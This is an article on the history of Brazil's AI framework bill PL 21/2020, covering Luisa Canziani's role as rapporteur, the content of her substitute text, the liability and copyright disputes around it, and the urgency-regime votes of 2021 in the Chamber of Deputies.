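# Luisa Canziani's appointment as rapporteur of Brazil's AI framework bill, PL 21/2020

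## The bill Eduardo Bismarck introduced in 2020

PL 21/2020 was a Brazilian bill (PL stands for *projeto de lei*) that set out general rules for artificial intelligence. Eduardo Bismarck, a federal deputy from the state of Ceará, introduced it on 4 February 2020 in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. The Chamber passed it on 29 September 2021, making it the first general AI bill to pass either house. The approved text was largely the work of Luisa Canziani, a deputy from Paraná and the bill's rapporteur, the legislator who studies a bill, reports on it and proposes changes. Her appointment mattered because a Brazilian rapporteur can offer a substitute text, a full replacement that the house votes on in place of the original, and so can have more influence over the wording than the deputy who introduced the bill. The bill never became law. In the timeline of Digital Policy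 Alert's *Introduced Bill 21/2020 to House of Representatives*, it ends in the Senate on 10 December 2024.

### The route of a Brazilian bill

An ordinary bill begins in one house, the initiating chamber, and then goes to the other, the revising chamber. A deputy's bill begins in the Chamber of Deputies. The chamber's president checks that the bill is in proper form and not plainly unconstitutional, then picks the committees that will examine it. The Constitution and Justice Committee examines every bill. Under the traditional procedure, the committees give their opinions and the full house, the plenary, votes, while under the "conclusive" procedure the committees' votes decide the matter. A bill passes by simple majority, with more than half of the members present.

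The revising chamber then follows much the same steps. If it rejects the bill, the bill fails. If it passes the bill unchanged, the text goes to the President of the Republic, who has fifteen working days to sign it or veto all or part of it. If the President does nothing in that time, the bill counts as signed. If the revising chamber passes the bill with changes, the text returns to the initiating chamber, which makes the final decision on those changes before the bill goes to the President.

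The Chamber attached PL 21/2020 to other bills on the same subject and considered them together. It also put the bill under an urgency regime, which lets the plenary vote before the committees have finished.

### What a framework bill is

Brazilians call this kind of bill a *marco legal*, a framework that sets principles and duties for a whole field and leaves the detailed rules for later. *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, a technical note by Salomão, Leme and colleagues that the Fundação Getulio Vargas published in August 2021, compares Bismarck's text with two earlier frameworks, the internet law of 2014 and the data protection law of 2018 (known as the LGPD), which also combine principles with rights and duties.

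Most AI bills in Congress are narrower than Bismarck's. PL 2537/2019 would require shops to put up a notice if they use facial recognition. PL 4678/2020 would create a register for blocking telemarketing calls and ban mass calling by AI robots. Checking whether a shop has put up a notice is easy, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI system respects "democratic values", one of the foundations in article 4 of Bismarck's bill. In *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a regulação da inteligência artificial (I.A.)*, the labour judge Oscar Krost asks what exactly that phrase means.

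In *Perspectivas e tendências regulatórias da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2022), Silva, Pita and Costa of the University of Brasília counted 28 bills touching on AI by the end of 2021: one from 2018, seven from 2019, twelve from 2020 and eight from 2021. Only four were general bills that tried to govern AI as a whole. Their table lists PL 21/2020 twice, once under each house, and leaves out three bills that the Chamber had joined to it. Correcting this gives 30 bills, still only six of them general.

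Bismarck's bill was a framework bill that set no fines and created no authority to impose them. By contrast, the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 included fines of up to 30 million euros or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

Commentators disagreed about how much that mattered. Salomão and colleagues considered the bill binding law because it placed duties on everyone who builds or runs an AI system, but they wanted penalties added. Krost feared that such an abstract text would end up as a mere recommendation. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica* (2021) found a structural problem in the bill even though it took the form of hard law. These views differ less than they seem to, because a court could have enforced the duties once somebody sued, but the bill gave no public body the job of looking for breaches.

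### Bismarck's reasons and the OECD

In the written justification, Bismarck argued that AI "is transforming societies, economic sectors and the world of work". He drew on the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose Council had adopted a Recommendation on AI in May 2019. Forty-two countries signed up to it, including Brazil, which is not an OECD member. The Recommendation is not binding, but Bismarck wrote that his bill's principles, rights and duties would be mandatory. He also pointed to the science ministry's public consultation on a national AI strategy, which was still open when he filed the bill.

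Bismarck's stated aims lean towards the economy. *A regulação da inteligência artificial e novos contornos para caracterização da responsabilidade* (Nascimento, Souza and Oliveira, 2021) quotes a passage in which he calls his approach human-centred, then lists research, innovation and productivity first and people's well-being further down.

The bill's articles clearly draw on the OECD's principles. The OECD's five principles are inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. The six in article 6 of the bill are beneficial purpose, human-centredness, non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, security, and accountability. The main difference is that the bill lists non-discrimination separately. The OECD's advice to governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for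 a changing labour market, reappears in article 10 as guidelines for federal, state and municipal authorities.

### What the sixteen articles contained

Article 2 defined an AI system as one based on a computational process that can, for a set of objectives defined by humans, make predictions and recommendations or take decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This is nearly a translation of the OECD's definition, and on a plain reading it is broad enough to cover a simple scoring formula as well as a neural network.

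Salomão and colleagues found the bill's drafting confused. They argued that AI is a field of knowledge, so a law on "the use of artificial intelligence" is like a law on the use of trigonometry, and that the law should instead regulate the tools that use AI to make decisions. Krost objected to the words "take decisions", arguing that only people decide and that the wording might lead the law to blame a thing instead of a person when something went wrong. Almeida, Zaganelli and Gonçalves (2020), in *Inteligência artificial*, had nearly the opposite concern, that the bill put responsibility so entirely on humans that it ignored how autonomous some systems already were.

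The humans in question were the "AI agents". The term can mislead a reader today, because these agents are people and organisations, not software. Development agents take part in designing a system, collecting its data, building and testing the model, or deploying it. Operation agents monitor and run it. Article 9 gave them these duties, each according to its role:

- make public which institution is responsible for the system
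- explain, on request, the criteria and procedures the system uses
- make sure the data comply with the LGPD
- deploy the system only after weighing its aims, benefits and risks, and shut it down if human control is no longer possible
- answer, "in the terms of the law", for the decisions the system takes
- protect it continuously against cyberattack

The shutdown duty is the most concrete item on the list. The duty to answer for decisions is much vaguer, since it relies on other laws to determine who is liable. Nascimento and colleagues read the split between the two kinds of agent as a way to allocate blame, with the developer answering for flaws in how the system was built and the operator for what it learned later in use. They concede that with neural networks it may be very hard to tell whether a fault was built in or learned.

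The bill also created an impact report, in which the agents would describe a system's life cycle and the measures for managing its risks at each stage. Nascimento and colleagues read the definition in article 2 as an obligation to produce one. Article 13 suggests a weaker rule, under which public authorities could ask the agents to publish such reports if the authorities justified the need. Salomão and colleagues complained that the text did not make clear under what conditions an authority could ask, or what the report had to contain.

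### A refused loan

Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application because of a score from an AI system. The software firm that built the system is the development agent, and the bank, which runs it, is the operation agent.

Under article 7, she could write to the bank at any time and ask which institution was responsible for the system. She could also ask for clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures that had counted against her, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. If the system had used sensitive data, such as information about her health, she could ask about that too. If the bank refused to answer, she could go to court under article 8, alone or as part of a collective action.

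She already had much of this. Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, and it obliges the company to explain its criteria on request, again subject to trade secrets. Bismarck's bill left that right unchanged. But his definition also covered systems that only *recommend*, so the bank would have owed her an explanation even if a clerk had looked at the score and made the decision. The LGPD is stronger when a company claims secrecy, because the national data protection authority can then audit the system for discrimination, and the bill had no equivalent.

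It is unclear how good an explanation she would have received. Salomão and colleagues asked whether a bank could satisfy article 7 with an explanation that only specialists would understand, and noted that some models are too opaque to explain completely. She could not have demanded the impact report, because article 13 gave that power to public authorities. The bill also set no fine for a bank that ignored its duties.

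### The earlier Senate bills and the joined bills

Senator Styvenson Valentim, of Rio Grande do Norte, had introduced two AI bills in 2019, before Bismarck's. PL 5051/2019, from September, set principles for the use of AI and provided that automated decision systems would only assist human decision-making, with the human supervisor liable for any damage. PL 5691/2019, from October, would have created a national AI policy, carried out through agreements, sectoral funds and joint programmes between public bodies and private institutions.

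Neither of the other two bills defined AI. Almeida and colleagues compared all three and judged Bismarck's the most coherent and complete, mainly because it had definitions and a duty to inform. That seems fair for the text as a whole, but PL 5051/2019 was clearer on liability because a victim could tell from it whom to sue.

The Chamber joined three other bills to PL 21/2020 for consideration together. Léo Moraes introduced PL 240/2020 a week after Bismarck's bill. It was a general AI law whose unusual clauses included a ban on AI as a weapon of war or defence and a probation period in academia for robots before they could be registered. Bosco Costa's PL 4120/2020, from August 2020, dealt with algorithms on digital platforms. It would have required operators of high-risk systems to publish an annual impact report, with penalties for noncompliance ranging from a warning to a ban on their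 activities.

Gustavo Fruet introduced PL 1969/2021 in May 2021, a month after the European proposal, which it resembles. It would have banned some systems, such as those that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups, and required certification for high-risk systems on a federal list. A public body would have supervised compliance and could have imposed fines. The rapporteur therefore received a stricter model alongside Bismarck's. When the Chamber approved Canziani's substitute in September 2021, it declared the three joined bills moot and archived them.

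### Seventeen months with little movement

PL 21/2020 reached the Chamber's Science and Technology Committee (CCTCI) on 12 February 2020. The bill was still with the committee when Krost checked the Chamber's website on 13 October. Digital Policy Alert has no entry between the bill's introduction and July 2021, the month of the urgency vote.

The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the delay. Silva and colleagues write that committees did not operate because of Covid-19 and that bills went straight to the plenary, but they are describing the Senate, not the Chamber of Deputies, where Bismarck had introduced his bill. Their account fits what happened to Valentim's two bills in the Senate. The Senate's science committee approved a public hearing on them on 12 February 2020, the same day that Bismarck's bill arrived in committee in the Chamber. The hearing never took place, and in March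 2022 the senators formally dispensed with it.

The evidence for the Chamber is thinner. Deputies were voting remotely by 25 March 2020, when, according to CriptoFácil's *Câmara vota projeto para incluir blockchain administração pública*, they took up PL 3443/2019, a bill on digital public services. The Chamber had therefore left its normal way of working within six weeks of PL 21/2020's arrival, which makes a stalled committee quite plausible. But a technology bill could still get a plenary vote in the middle of the pandemic if enough deputies wanted one. Idle committees might explain why PL 21/2020 sat in the CCTCI through 2020, but not why nobody took it past the committee until July 2021. The likelier reason for that is that no one with the power to speed it up was in a hurry for most of those seventeen months.

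## How Luisa Canziani became rapporteur and what she changed

The Chamber's rules do not let deputies act as rapporteur of their own bills, so Bismarck, who introduced PL 21/2020, could not take the role. In a committee, the chair chooses the rapporteur. The rapporteur writes an opinion (*parecer*) recommending that the committee approve the bill, with or without changes, or reject it. The opinion has no force until the committee votes for it.

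A rapporteur can support a bill and still remove many of its obligations, as Canziani did with PL 21/2020. The Science and Technology Committee's yearbook, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Relatório de Atividades 2021*, has another example. As rapporteur of a bill for a national week of ethics and citizenship, Luiza Erundina merged four joined bills into a substitute, added the fight against corruption to the theme, and removed a duty on states, municipalities, Congress and broadcasters to publicise the week.

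A committee chair names rapporteurs and decides what the committee discusses and when, but does not write the opinion. In 2025, Canziani chaired the special committee on a later AI bill, and the Chamber's president picked deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as its rapporteur, according to Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança*.

If a bill reaches the plenary before the committees have given their opinions, the president of the Chamber of Deputies names a plenary rapporteur, who delivers the missing opinions on the floor. One deputy often speaks for several committees. An April 2021 Chamber agenda lists Vanda Milani as the rapporteur on one bill for the committees on labour, consumer protection and women's rights. She proposed a substitute text on behalf of the labour committee and recommended the same text on behalf of the consumer committee. This is quick, but one person does work that the rules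 normally divide among several committees.

### Canziani's career before the bill

Luisa Canziani, a lawyer from Paraná, won her seat in 2018 and belonged to the PTB, the Brazilian Labour Party, when she worked on the bill. According to MDWiki's *Luísa Canziani*, she took office at 22, succeeding her father, who had served five consecutive terms.

Much of Canziani's early committee work concerned technology. The Câmara dos Deputados' 2020 activity page, *Luisa Canziani*, lists her as a full member of the special committees on startups and on virtual currencies, and of a working group on 5G. She also sat on the education and women's rights committees. The page records 87 proposals that she wrote that year, but only two for which she was rapporteur.

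Canziani was only an alternate on the Science and Technology Committee. Alternates stand in for absent full members, but they could also serve as rapporteurs. The committee's 2021 membership list also names Eduardo Cury and Celina Leão as alternates, and both reported on bills there that year.

### Who appointed her, and when

No available record gives the date Canziani became rapporteur, and it is unclear who appointed her. The earliest dated evidence comes from a public hearing on 8 July 2021. She was then rapporteur of the AI proposals in the Science and Technology Committee, according to a report on the hearing from the Chamber's news agency, republished by ABES, the Brazilian Association of Software Companies.

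The committee's chair would have chosen the rapporteur. Aliel Machado, a PSB deputy who, like Canziani, was from Paraná, became chair on 10 March 2021. He succeeded Félix Mendonça Júnior of the PDT, Bismarck's party. Machado is more likely to have chosen Canziani, but this is a guess based on how little happened to the bill in 2020.

It is also unclear whether she received a second appointment for the plenary. Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha* describes her defending the text on the floor as its rapporteur, which is consistent with a plenary appointment but doesn't prove there was one. If the committees had not yet given their opinions, the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, would have had to name a rapporteur, and he would ordinarily have kept the deputy who already knew the text.

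### The Digital Front explanation

Canziani was already rapporteur in July 2021, and the Chamber passed her text on 29 September. Silva and colleagues therefore cannot be right that she became rapporteur because she took over the presidency of the Digital Front in October. Her predecessor as the Front's president, Vinicius Poit of the Novo party, led it while she was working on the bill.

The Digital Front (*Frente Parlamentar Mista da Economia e Cidadania Digital*) is a cross-party group of legislators interested in the digital economy. It has no formal power over bills or appointments, but it can organise support for a text. In its account of the bill, which Silva and colleagues quote, the Front praised Canziani's substitute for guiding the use of AI without restricting it, and said it defended the same approach.

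Silva and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the Front was close to industry. The president of Google in Brazil, Fabio Coelho, opened the ceremony at which Canziani took over, which was held after the vote. The Front also takes advice from the Instituto Cidadania Digital, which technology executives and trade bodies fund and lead, according to reporting in The Intercept that Silva and colleagues cite. This is decent evidence about whom the Front listened to, but it doesn't explain her appointment as rapporteur months earlier.

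A weaker version of their explanation might still be true. Perhaps Canziani was already active in the Front by mid-2021 and its members wanted her as rapporteur. Groups like this seldom choose a stranger as president, so she probably had some earlier involvement. But no available source documents it, and two details weaken the case. Poit, who led the Front at the time, appears as a full member on the committee's 2021 list, so he was the obvious candidate if leading the Front was the qualification. And in their September thanks, the business groups supporting the bill praised the Front and Canziani separately.

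Her work on the AI bill may even have made her a natural choice to lead the Front in October. Her record on startups, virtual currencies and 5G would explain her appointment as rapporteur at least as well as the Front does, though nobody involved appears to have given that as the reason either.

### The search for earlier drafts

Canziani presented her substitute on 28 September 2021, the day before the vote. The final text, which the Câmara dos Deputados dated 30 September, may include changes that other deputies made on the floor.

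There is little evidence of earlier drafts. Data Privacy Brasil was still commenting on Bismarck's wording in the note it sent in after the July hearing. In the undated *Proposta para aperfeiçoamento do Substitutivo ao PL 21/20*, Maranhão, Vainzof and colleagues offered extra chapters for "the substitute". They cite a law of June 2021, so they wrote after that. They place the bill's objectives in article 5, as Bismarck did, but the approved text has them in article 3. They may have had an early draft that kept the old numbering, or they may have cited the original bill.

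### A narrower definition and fewer duties

The substitute cut the bill from sixteen articles to ten. It kept Bismarck's general idea of an AI system as one that works towards objectives set by humans, but added that the system must be able to learn to perceive and interpret its surroundings. It excluded automation that only follows preset parameters and lacks this ability. A bank that scored loan applicants with a fixed formula would probably not have been covered by the law.

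The definition also listed techniques: machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical methods. The list closely follows an annex to the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which Salomão and colleagues had quoted in their note. The two halves of the definition fit together badly, because many logic-based systems apply rules a programmer wrote, without learning anything.

Canziani removed Article 9 of Bismarck's bill, including the shutdown duty. She kept some of the other duties on "AI agents" but softened them into principles. Agents were to document how they managed their systems internally and to use reasonable, economically viable measures against risk. On bias, the text contained only a "recommendation" that they try to identify and reduce it.

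A woman whose bank refused her a loan because of an AI score would have been entitled to less information under Canziani's substitute than under Bismarck's text. Bismarck's text would have let her ask for the criteria and procedures behind the decision. Under the substitute, she could have learned which company ran the system, but she could have learned only its "general criteria", and only if the system posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights. She would have kept her separate rights under the data protection law.

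### From company reports to government reports

The substitute also dropped Bismarck's impact report, which companies would have prepared. It instead required public authorities to hold a public consultation and analyse the impact of any rules affecting AI before adopting them.

Authorities could still request information about a system's safety measures, subject to trade secrets, but only where they found a high risk in a particular case. That might have been enough for a regulator who already suspected a problem, but it would have done little to help regulators find problems they didn't yet suspect.

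Maranhão and colleagues proposed that nobody could put a high-risk system into use without first mapping its risks, checking its training data for discriminatory bias, documenting its design and testing its accuracy and security. The system would also have to log events automatically while it ran. The approved text includes none of these requirements.

### Sectoral regulators and self-regulation

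Bismarck's bill had named no regulator. The substitute divided regulation among existing bodies. For example, the central bank might deal with AI in lending and the health regulator with AI in medicine. These bodies would set rights and duties in their own fields, monitor how companies managed risk and recognise self-regulatory institutions. The federal government would settle the details by regulation.

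The bodies would have been allowed to write specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to ensure compliance with existing law. They would also have had to weigh a system's risks against its benefits and against the risks of similar systems that did not use AI. The last comparison is sensible, because if a human loan officer discriminates just as much, the AI is not the whole problem. The "absolutely necessary" test is much harder to defend, since a regulated company could challenge almost any new rule by arguing that an older law already covered the matter.

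Canziani's text made self-regulation a foundation of AI policy, though it had not been among the foundations or objectives in Bismarck's bill, and allowed codes of conduct to count as a sign of compliance. Silva and colleagues objected that the text did not explain how self-regulation would work or what its limits were. That criticism is fair, as a more detailed proposal from Maranhão and colleagues shows. It would have required a self-regulatory institution to run a complaints platform, include consumer groups and universities on its decision-making body, have an independent ombudsman and report to the science ministry every six months.

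Self-regulation had support outside industry too. Salomão and colleagues, who wanted penalties in the bill, had also recommended encouraging sector-specific rules of this kind.

Another clause reserved AI legislation to the federal level. This mattered because states had begun to act. Ceará, Bismarck's home state, had a 2021 law requiring human supervision of all AI systems. At the July hearing, the ABES representative, Loren Spíndola, had cited such state initiatives as a reason for a national framework.

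Canziani told the plenary that she had taken risk-based management from the European Union and the concept of AI from the OECD. Her text uses their vocabulary, but the European proposal attached bans, advance requirements and fines to its risk categories, while hers left almost all of these for regulators to decide later.

### The copyright exception

The substitute added one entirely new provision. Under article 5, using protected data, databases and texts to train AI systems would not infringe copyright as long as it did not affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work. The law firm Mayer Brown (2021) noted that Brazil's copyright law had no such exception.

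Under this condition, the exception might not apply if a publisher sells licences for AI training, because unlicensed training arguably cuts into the normal exploitation of its books. The exception's legal effect could also have been disputed, because the text lists it among the bill's principles and does not amend the copyright law.

Silva and colleagues criticise nearly everything else in the substitute but praise this clause, arguing that copyright had become a barrier to AI development in Brazil, including academic research. Their praise is not fully independent, because one of them, Marina Pita, discloses in a footnote that she had lobbied for the exception. She adds that neither she nor her co-authors had any other involvement with the bill. Pita belonged to Intervozes, a civil society group that works on communication rights, so at least one of the substitute's additions had a supporter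 outside industry.

### The dispute over liability

Bismarck had left liability to other laws. Canziani's text added a default that rules on liability for AI should require fault unless the law provided otherwise. Under fault-based liability, a victim must prove the damage, its cause, and that the defendant acted carelessly or intentionally. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove fault. Her text would also have required the rules to consider each agent's actual part in the harm and whether it had made reasonable efforts to follow good practice.

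There were two exceptions. Companies would be strictly liable to consumers, but only "to the limit" of their participation in the harm. Public bodies, and private companies providing public services, would be liable for damage their agents caused to others.

After the Chamber's vote, a group of jurists wrote an open letter asking the Senate to reject the default. According to Silva and colleagues, the jurists argued that victims might not get the full compensation the constitution guarantees and that companies would have too little reason to take precautions. They also argued that investment in research would suffer, because companies could release systems without properly studying their effects and face very little risk of having to pay.

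Fifteen business and technology bodies made the case for the substitute in ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021), which they signed before the vote. They welcomed a rule that made agents responsible according to their activities and within the limits of their participation, and pointed out that the text preserved existing law for consumers and the state. They argued that Brazil's legal system already protected individual rights, so AI needed neither a new authority nor its own penalties, especially when public money was short.

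The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The manifesto defends dividing liability by participation and never mentions fault. A law could hold each company strictly liable for its own share of the harm. That would give the signatories most of what they asked for and meet much of the jurists' objection.

The text did not require consumers to prove fault, so Silva and colleagues also overstate the problem when they write that even a consumer would have to. The customer with the refused loan could have sued her bank without proving carelessness, but the bank could have tried to use the words "to the limit" to pass most of the blame to its software supplier. Brazil's consumer code generally lets a victim claim the whole amount from any company that shares responsibility for the harm. The substitute told courts to observe that code too, and it is hard to see how they could have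 followed both rules.

The jurists' objection is strongest for people who are not consumers. Suppose an employer's AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant. She bought nothing from the employer or the software company, so under the default rule she would need to show that one of them had been careless. That would require knowing how they built and tested the system, and the substitute removed the impact report that might have contained this information. The jurists' claim about investment is less convincing, since a lower risk of being sued normally makes a field more attractive to investors, even if some of the money goes to careless companies.

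## The urgency regime and the votes of July and September 2021

The Chamber put PL 21/2020 under urgency on 6 July 2021, so Canziani's substitute went straight to the plenary without a committee vote. She presented her opinion there on 29 September, and deputies approved her text the same day by 413 votes to 15.

### Urgency under article 155

The Chamber's internal rules let deputies speed up a bill in two ways. Under ordinary urgency (articles 153 and 154), a third of the deputies can make the request, but the plenary cannot vote on a new request while two bills are already under urgency. Article 155, which has no such limit, covers matters of "relevant and pressing national interest". An absolute majority of deputies (257 of 513), or party leaders who together represent that many, must sign the request, and an absolute majority must then approve it. Because leaders can sign for their whole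 parties, the leaders of a few large parties can file a request without collecting other signatures.

Once the urgency request passes, the plenary can take up the bill immediately, without waiting for the committees to finish or observing the usual intervals between steps. The Chamber must still publish and distribute the text, enough deputies must be present to vote, and either the committees or a rapporteur must give an opinion, which can be oral. Speakers get half the usual time, and after six have spoken, an absolute majority can close the discussion.

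The President can also request urgency without a vote, under article 64 of the Constitution, but only for bills that he or she introduced. Each house then has 45 days to decide, and if it misses the deadline, most of its other business stops until it votes. Dilma Rousseff used this power in September 2013 for the bill that became Brazil's internet law, and the bill held up the Chamber's agenda until deputies passed it in March 2014. Article 155 lets the Chamber vote at once but sets no deadline, and PL 21/2020 waited another 85 days.

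Bismarck was a deputy, so his bill was not eligible for presidential urgency. The Chamber almost certainly used article 155, although the official summary of the session, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021* (2021), does not give the article or the number of the request. After PL 21/2020, the summary lists urgency requests for three more proposals: a change to the general law on sport, vaccine priority for groups including pregnant and breastfeeding women, and a prize for women in science. Under ordinary urgency, the plenary would have had to stop granting requests once two bills had that status.

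### The vote on 6 July

The deputies met online, using a remote voting system that the Chamber of Deputies had set up by Resolution 14/2020. The Chamber describes the system as an exceptional measure to keep the plenary working during the Covid-19 emergency.

Five deputies from four parties spoke on the request: Bohn Gass and Henrique Fontana for the Workers' Party (PT), Vicentinho Júnior for the Liberal Party, Wolney Queiroz for Bismarck's PDT, and Talíria Petrone for the left-wing PSOL. They were advising their parties' deputies how to vote, but the summary does not record what they advised. Fontana also called for the impeachment of President Jair Bolsonaro, and Vicentinho Júnior also congratulated a mayor on the progress of vaccination. According to the summary, Canziani spoke later in the session on the vaccine request but not on the AI bill.

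Petrone also asked the Chamber's presidency to publish the agenda with proper notice. Late notice matters more for an urgency request than for most votes, because a party caught by surprise may have to decide on the spot whether a bill can skip committee review. The summary does not show how late the agenda came out that day.

It also gives no vote count, and there may never have been one, because the Chamber often approves urgency requests by symbolic vote, in which the presiding deputy declares the result without a tally.

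The deputies voted only on the urgency request that day, not on the bill itself. Some later accounts wrongly give that day, or at least that month, as the date the Chamber passed the bill. Digital Policy Alert's timeline suggests as much, and a workshop paper on a site run by NIC.br, the body that manages Brazil's internet domain names, dates the approval to July 2021. PL 21/2020 was still waiting for its vote in the Chamber on 16 July, when the Senado Federal, the upper house, held a debate on a separate AI bill.

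### The hearing on 8 July

Two days after the urgency vote, deputies held a public hearing on the bill, which no longer needed committee approval. ABES, the software association, published an account of the hearing that covers five outside speakers, three of them from industry bodies.

Rafael Sebben, of the IT companies' federation Fenainfo, opposed any regulation. He argued that the data protection law and the consumer code already covered much of what the bills proposed, and he feared that more rules would strain a fast-moving sector. Ítalo Nogueira of Assespro, a federation of IT associations, wanted the bills amended to regulate only the use of AI, not research and development, and to offer the sector more support and lighter penalties. Bismarck's bill contained no penalties, so Nogueira was presumably referring to the joined bills, at least two of which included them. Loren Spíndola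 of ABES also asked for changes but thought a framework would give companies more legal certainty.

Fábio Cozman, who directed the University of São Paulo's Center for Artificial Intelligence, urged caution. He said that AI was changing quickly and that even its basic terms were hard to define, and he did not want Congress to constrain the country with excessive rules. He noted that the European Union expected to spend two or three years discussing its own proposal, which ended up taking a little over three. His advice would have suited industry, which wanted light rules, but it was also a reason not to rush the bill.

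Gustavo Rodrigues of IRIS, a research institute on internet and society, spoke of an "abyss" between companies' ethical promises and their discriminatory uses of AI, and he asked Congress to go beyond ethics to rights and obligations. He also wanted a slower process in which many sectors took part, as they had for the internet law and the data protection law.

The internet law is a good example of what he was asking for. The government ran two rounds of online consultation in 2009 and 2010 before sending Congress the bill, which later went through the Chamber under presidential urgency. A bill can therefore have both wide consultation and a fast-track procedure if the consultation comes first.

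Canziani replied that the Chamber had approved urgency partly to "take this discussion to the Plenary and give prominence to the agenda". She promised plenty of dialogue and listening so that the text would be ready for a vote. She was partly right about the urgency. The bill had sat in committee for seventeen months with little movement, and by late July Salomão and colleagues were already gathering material for their note on it, which opens with an objection to the urgency.

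### The written objections in August

In a note dated 16 August, Salomão and colleagues argued that a plenary vote under urgency was incompatible with the public debate the subject needed, because there was not yet even a minimal consensus on it. They asked for more hearings, public consultations and a working group.

For comparison, they cited the European Commission's AI proposal, which drew on 1,215 contributions, including 406 from citizens, 352 from companies and business associations, and 160 from civil society. The Commission gathered these before it wrote the proposal. The equivalent period in Brazil would be the months before February 2020, when the science ministry was consulting the public about a national AI strategy rather than a law.

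The FGV researchers also warned that without a more mature debate Brazil would import other countries' ethical standards and ignore its own circumstances. In September, Canziani told the plenary, as a point in the bill's favour, that she had used the best of international experience. She and the researchers may not have disagreed much about which foreign models were worth studying, since they too recommended the European approach to risk, but the researchers wanted time for Brazilians to discuss how well it fitted.

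In its note, Data Privacy Brasil, whose founder Bruno Bioni had spoken at a hearing of the Science and Technology Committee, objected to the bill's content but not to the urgency regime. It called structural changes urgent, so that Brazil would not enter the regulatory debate already behind. It also wanted more public participation, mainly in how institutions would govern AI once the law existed. For example, it proposed a council with members from several sectors and wanted the people affected by high-risk systems to help prepare the impact reports.

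### The debate and vote on 29 September

The AI bill was one of four that the Chamber passed that day, according to Congresso em Foco. The others dealt with a cooking-gas subsidy, the killing of dogs and cats in animal-control centres, and job placement for women who had suffered violence.

Deputies first had to deal with a motion to take the AI bill off the agenda, as the Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021) shows. Canziani then delivered her opinion, and Leo de Brito, a PT deputy from Acre, argued for postponing the discussion by one session because the text needed adjustments. Parties that lack the votes to defeat a bill often use such motions to obstruct it, since the plenary has to settle each one before moving on.

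Canziani told the plenary that failing to approve the bill that day would discourage investment in technology. This is a weak reason to refuse a delay of one session, because the bill still had to go to the Senate and investors would not have had a law to rely on either way.

Five deputies and Canziani spoke in the main discussion. Brito then withdrew the PT's obstruction motions, and the party voted for the bill. Neither account explains the change. The PT may have reached an agreement on the wording, because the deputies voted on a *subemenda substitutiva global* rather than on Canziani's original substitute. This is the Chamber's term for a consolidated text that a rapporteur offers in response to floor amendments. She had probably revised the substitute since the day before, but it is unclear whether any of the changes were for the PT.

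Bosco Costa and Léo Moraes, who had introduced two of the joined bills, advised their parties on the vote even though approving Canziani's text would shelve their own. They presumably advised in favour, since Congresso em Foco reports that PSOL was the only party to vote against. Petrone said PSOL thought there had been too little discussion and too few hearings. PSOL had won ten seats in the 2018 election, so some of the fifteen votes against must have come from deputies who broke with their parties.

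Bismarck thanked Canziani and the party leaders after the vote. He also thanked Caroline Tauk, a federal judge and one of the researchers behind the FGV note that had called for more time. The Câmara dos Deputados summary does not include his reason for thanking her, but the gesture suggests that the bill's supporters had been in touch with at least one of its critics.

The PT then forced separate votes on two amendments, and the Chamber rejected both. One would have required a prior impact study for high-risk AI projects, with a public report of the results. The other would have given users an effective role in preventing AI systems from discriminating.

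The impact study was a more demanding version of the impact report that Canziani had removed from Bismarck's text, and it was close to what Data Privacy Brasil had proposed in its note. The idea had gone from civil society to the floor of the Chamber in about a month, but only as an amendment from a party that had already given up its means of delay.

### Whether urgency cut the debate short

The complaints from PSOL and the FGV researchers rest on much the same argument, that a general law on AI needs wide public debate before the vote. Urgency removed the committee stage, where Congress would normally have held that debate. In their view, nothing adequate replaced it, so the Chamber voted too soon.

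The bill's supporters thought much of the debate over AI could wait. In their manifesto, ABES and fourteen other associations wrote that the discussion had matured enough for a law based on principles. They accepted that more detailed debate was still needed, but thought it would depend on observing how AI worked in particular sectors. Waiting is reasonable for a principle such as transparency, which regulators can define in more detail later, but less so for the rule on fault-based liability or the copyright exception, both of which could have affected court cases as soon as the law took effect.

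The claim about the committee stage is only partly right. There had been little committee debate for urgency to interrupt, and the only hearing with a firm date came after the urgency vote. Without urgency, however, a committee would also have had to vote on the substitute. Its members might have had longer to study it, since the "conclusive" procedure normally gives them five sessions to propose amendments to a rapporteur's substitute.

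Whether anything replaced that stage depends on which text is meant. The two votes were 85 days apart, or more than seventy days excluding the parliamentary recess in the second half of July. In that time, people spoke at the hearing and wrote detailed notes with alternative wording. The vote was hardly a surprise, though the period was shorter than the year or more of consultation that Rodrigues had in mind.

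Almost all of this debate, however, was about Bismarck's text. Data Privacy Brasil, which was still looking up sources on 27 August, went through his articles one by one. Canziani presented her substitute on 28 September, so anyone who had not seen a draft had one day to read ten articles of mostly new law. If she revised it again on the floor, there was even less time to read the final wording.

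The business associations seem to have been better placed. Their manifesto describes the substitute in some detail, gives 28 September as the date Canziani presented it, and asks the Chamber to approve it. Without an earlier draft, the fifteen organisations would have had to read the text, agree on a three-page response and sign it in about a day. They could have done that, especially if they had prepared most of the manifesto beforehand, but it seems more likely that at least some of them had seen a draft. If so, the short notice was a bigger problem for the bill's critics than for its supporters.

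The objection to haste therefore applies much more to the September vote than to the July one. Article 155 allowed the Chamber to vote a day after the substitute appeared but did not require it to. Canziani could have published her text in August and still used the urgency regime to bring it to the plenary in September. Jurists would then have had several weeks to challenge the liability rule while deputies could still change it, instead of having to appeal to the Senate afterwards.

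## Why the Chamber moved in 2021 and what came of it

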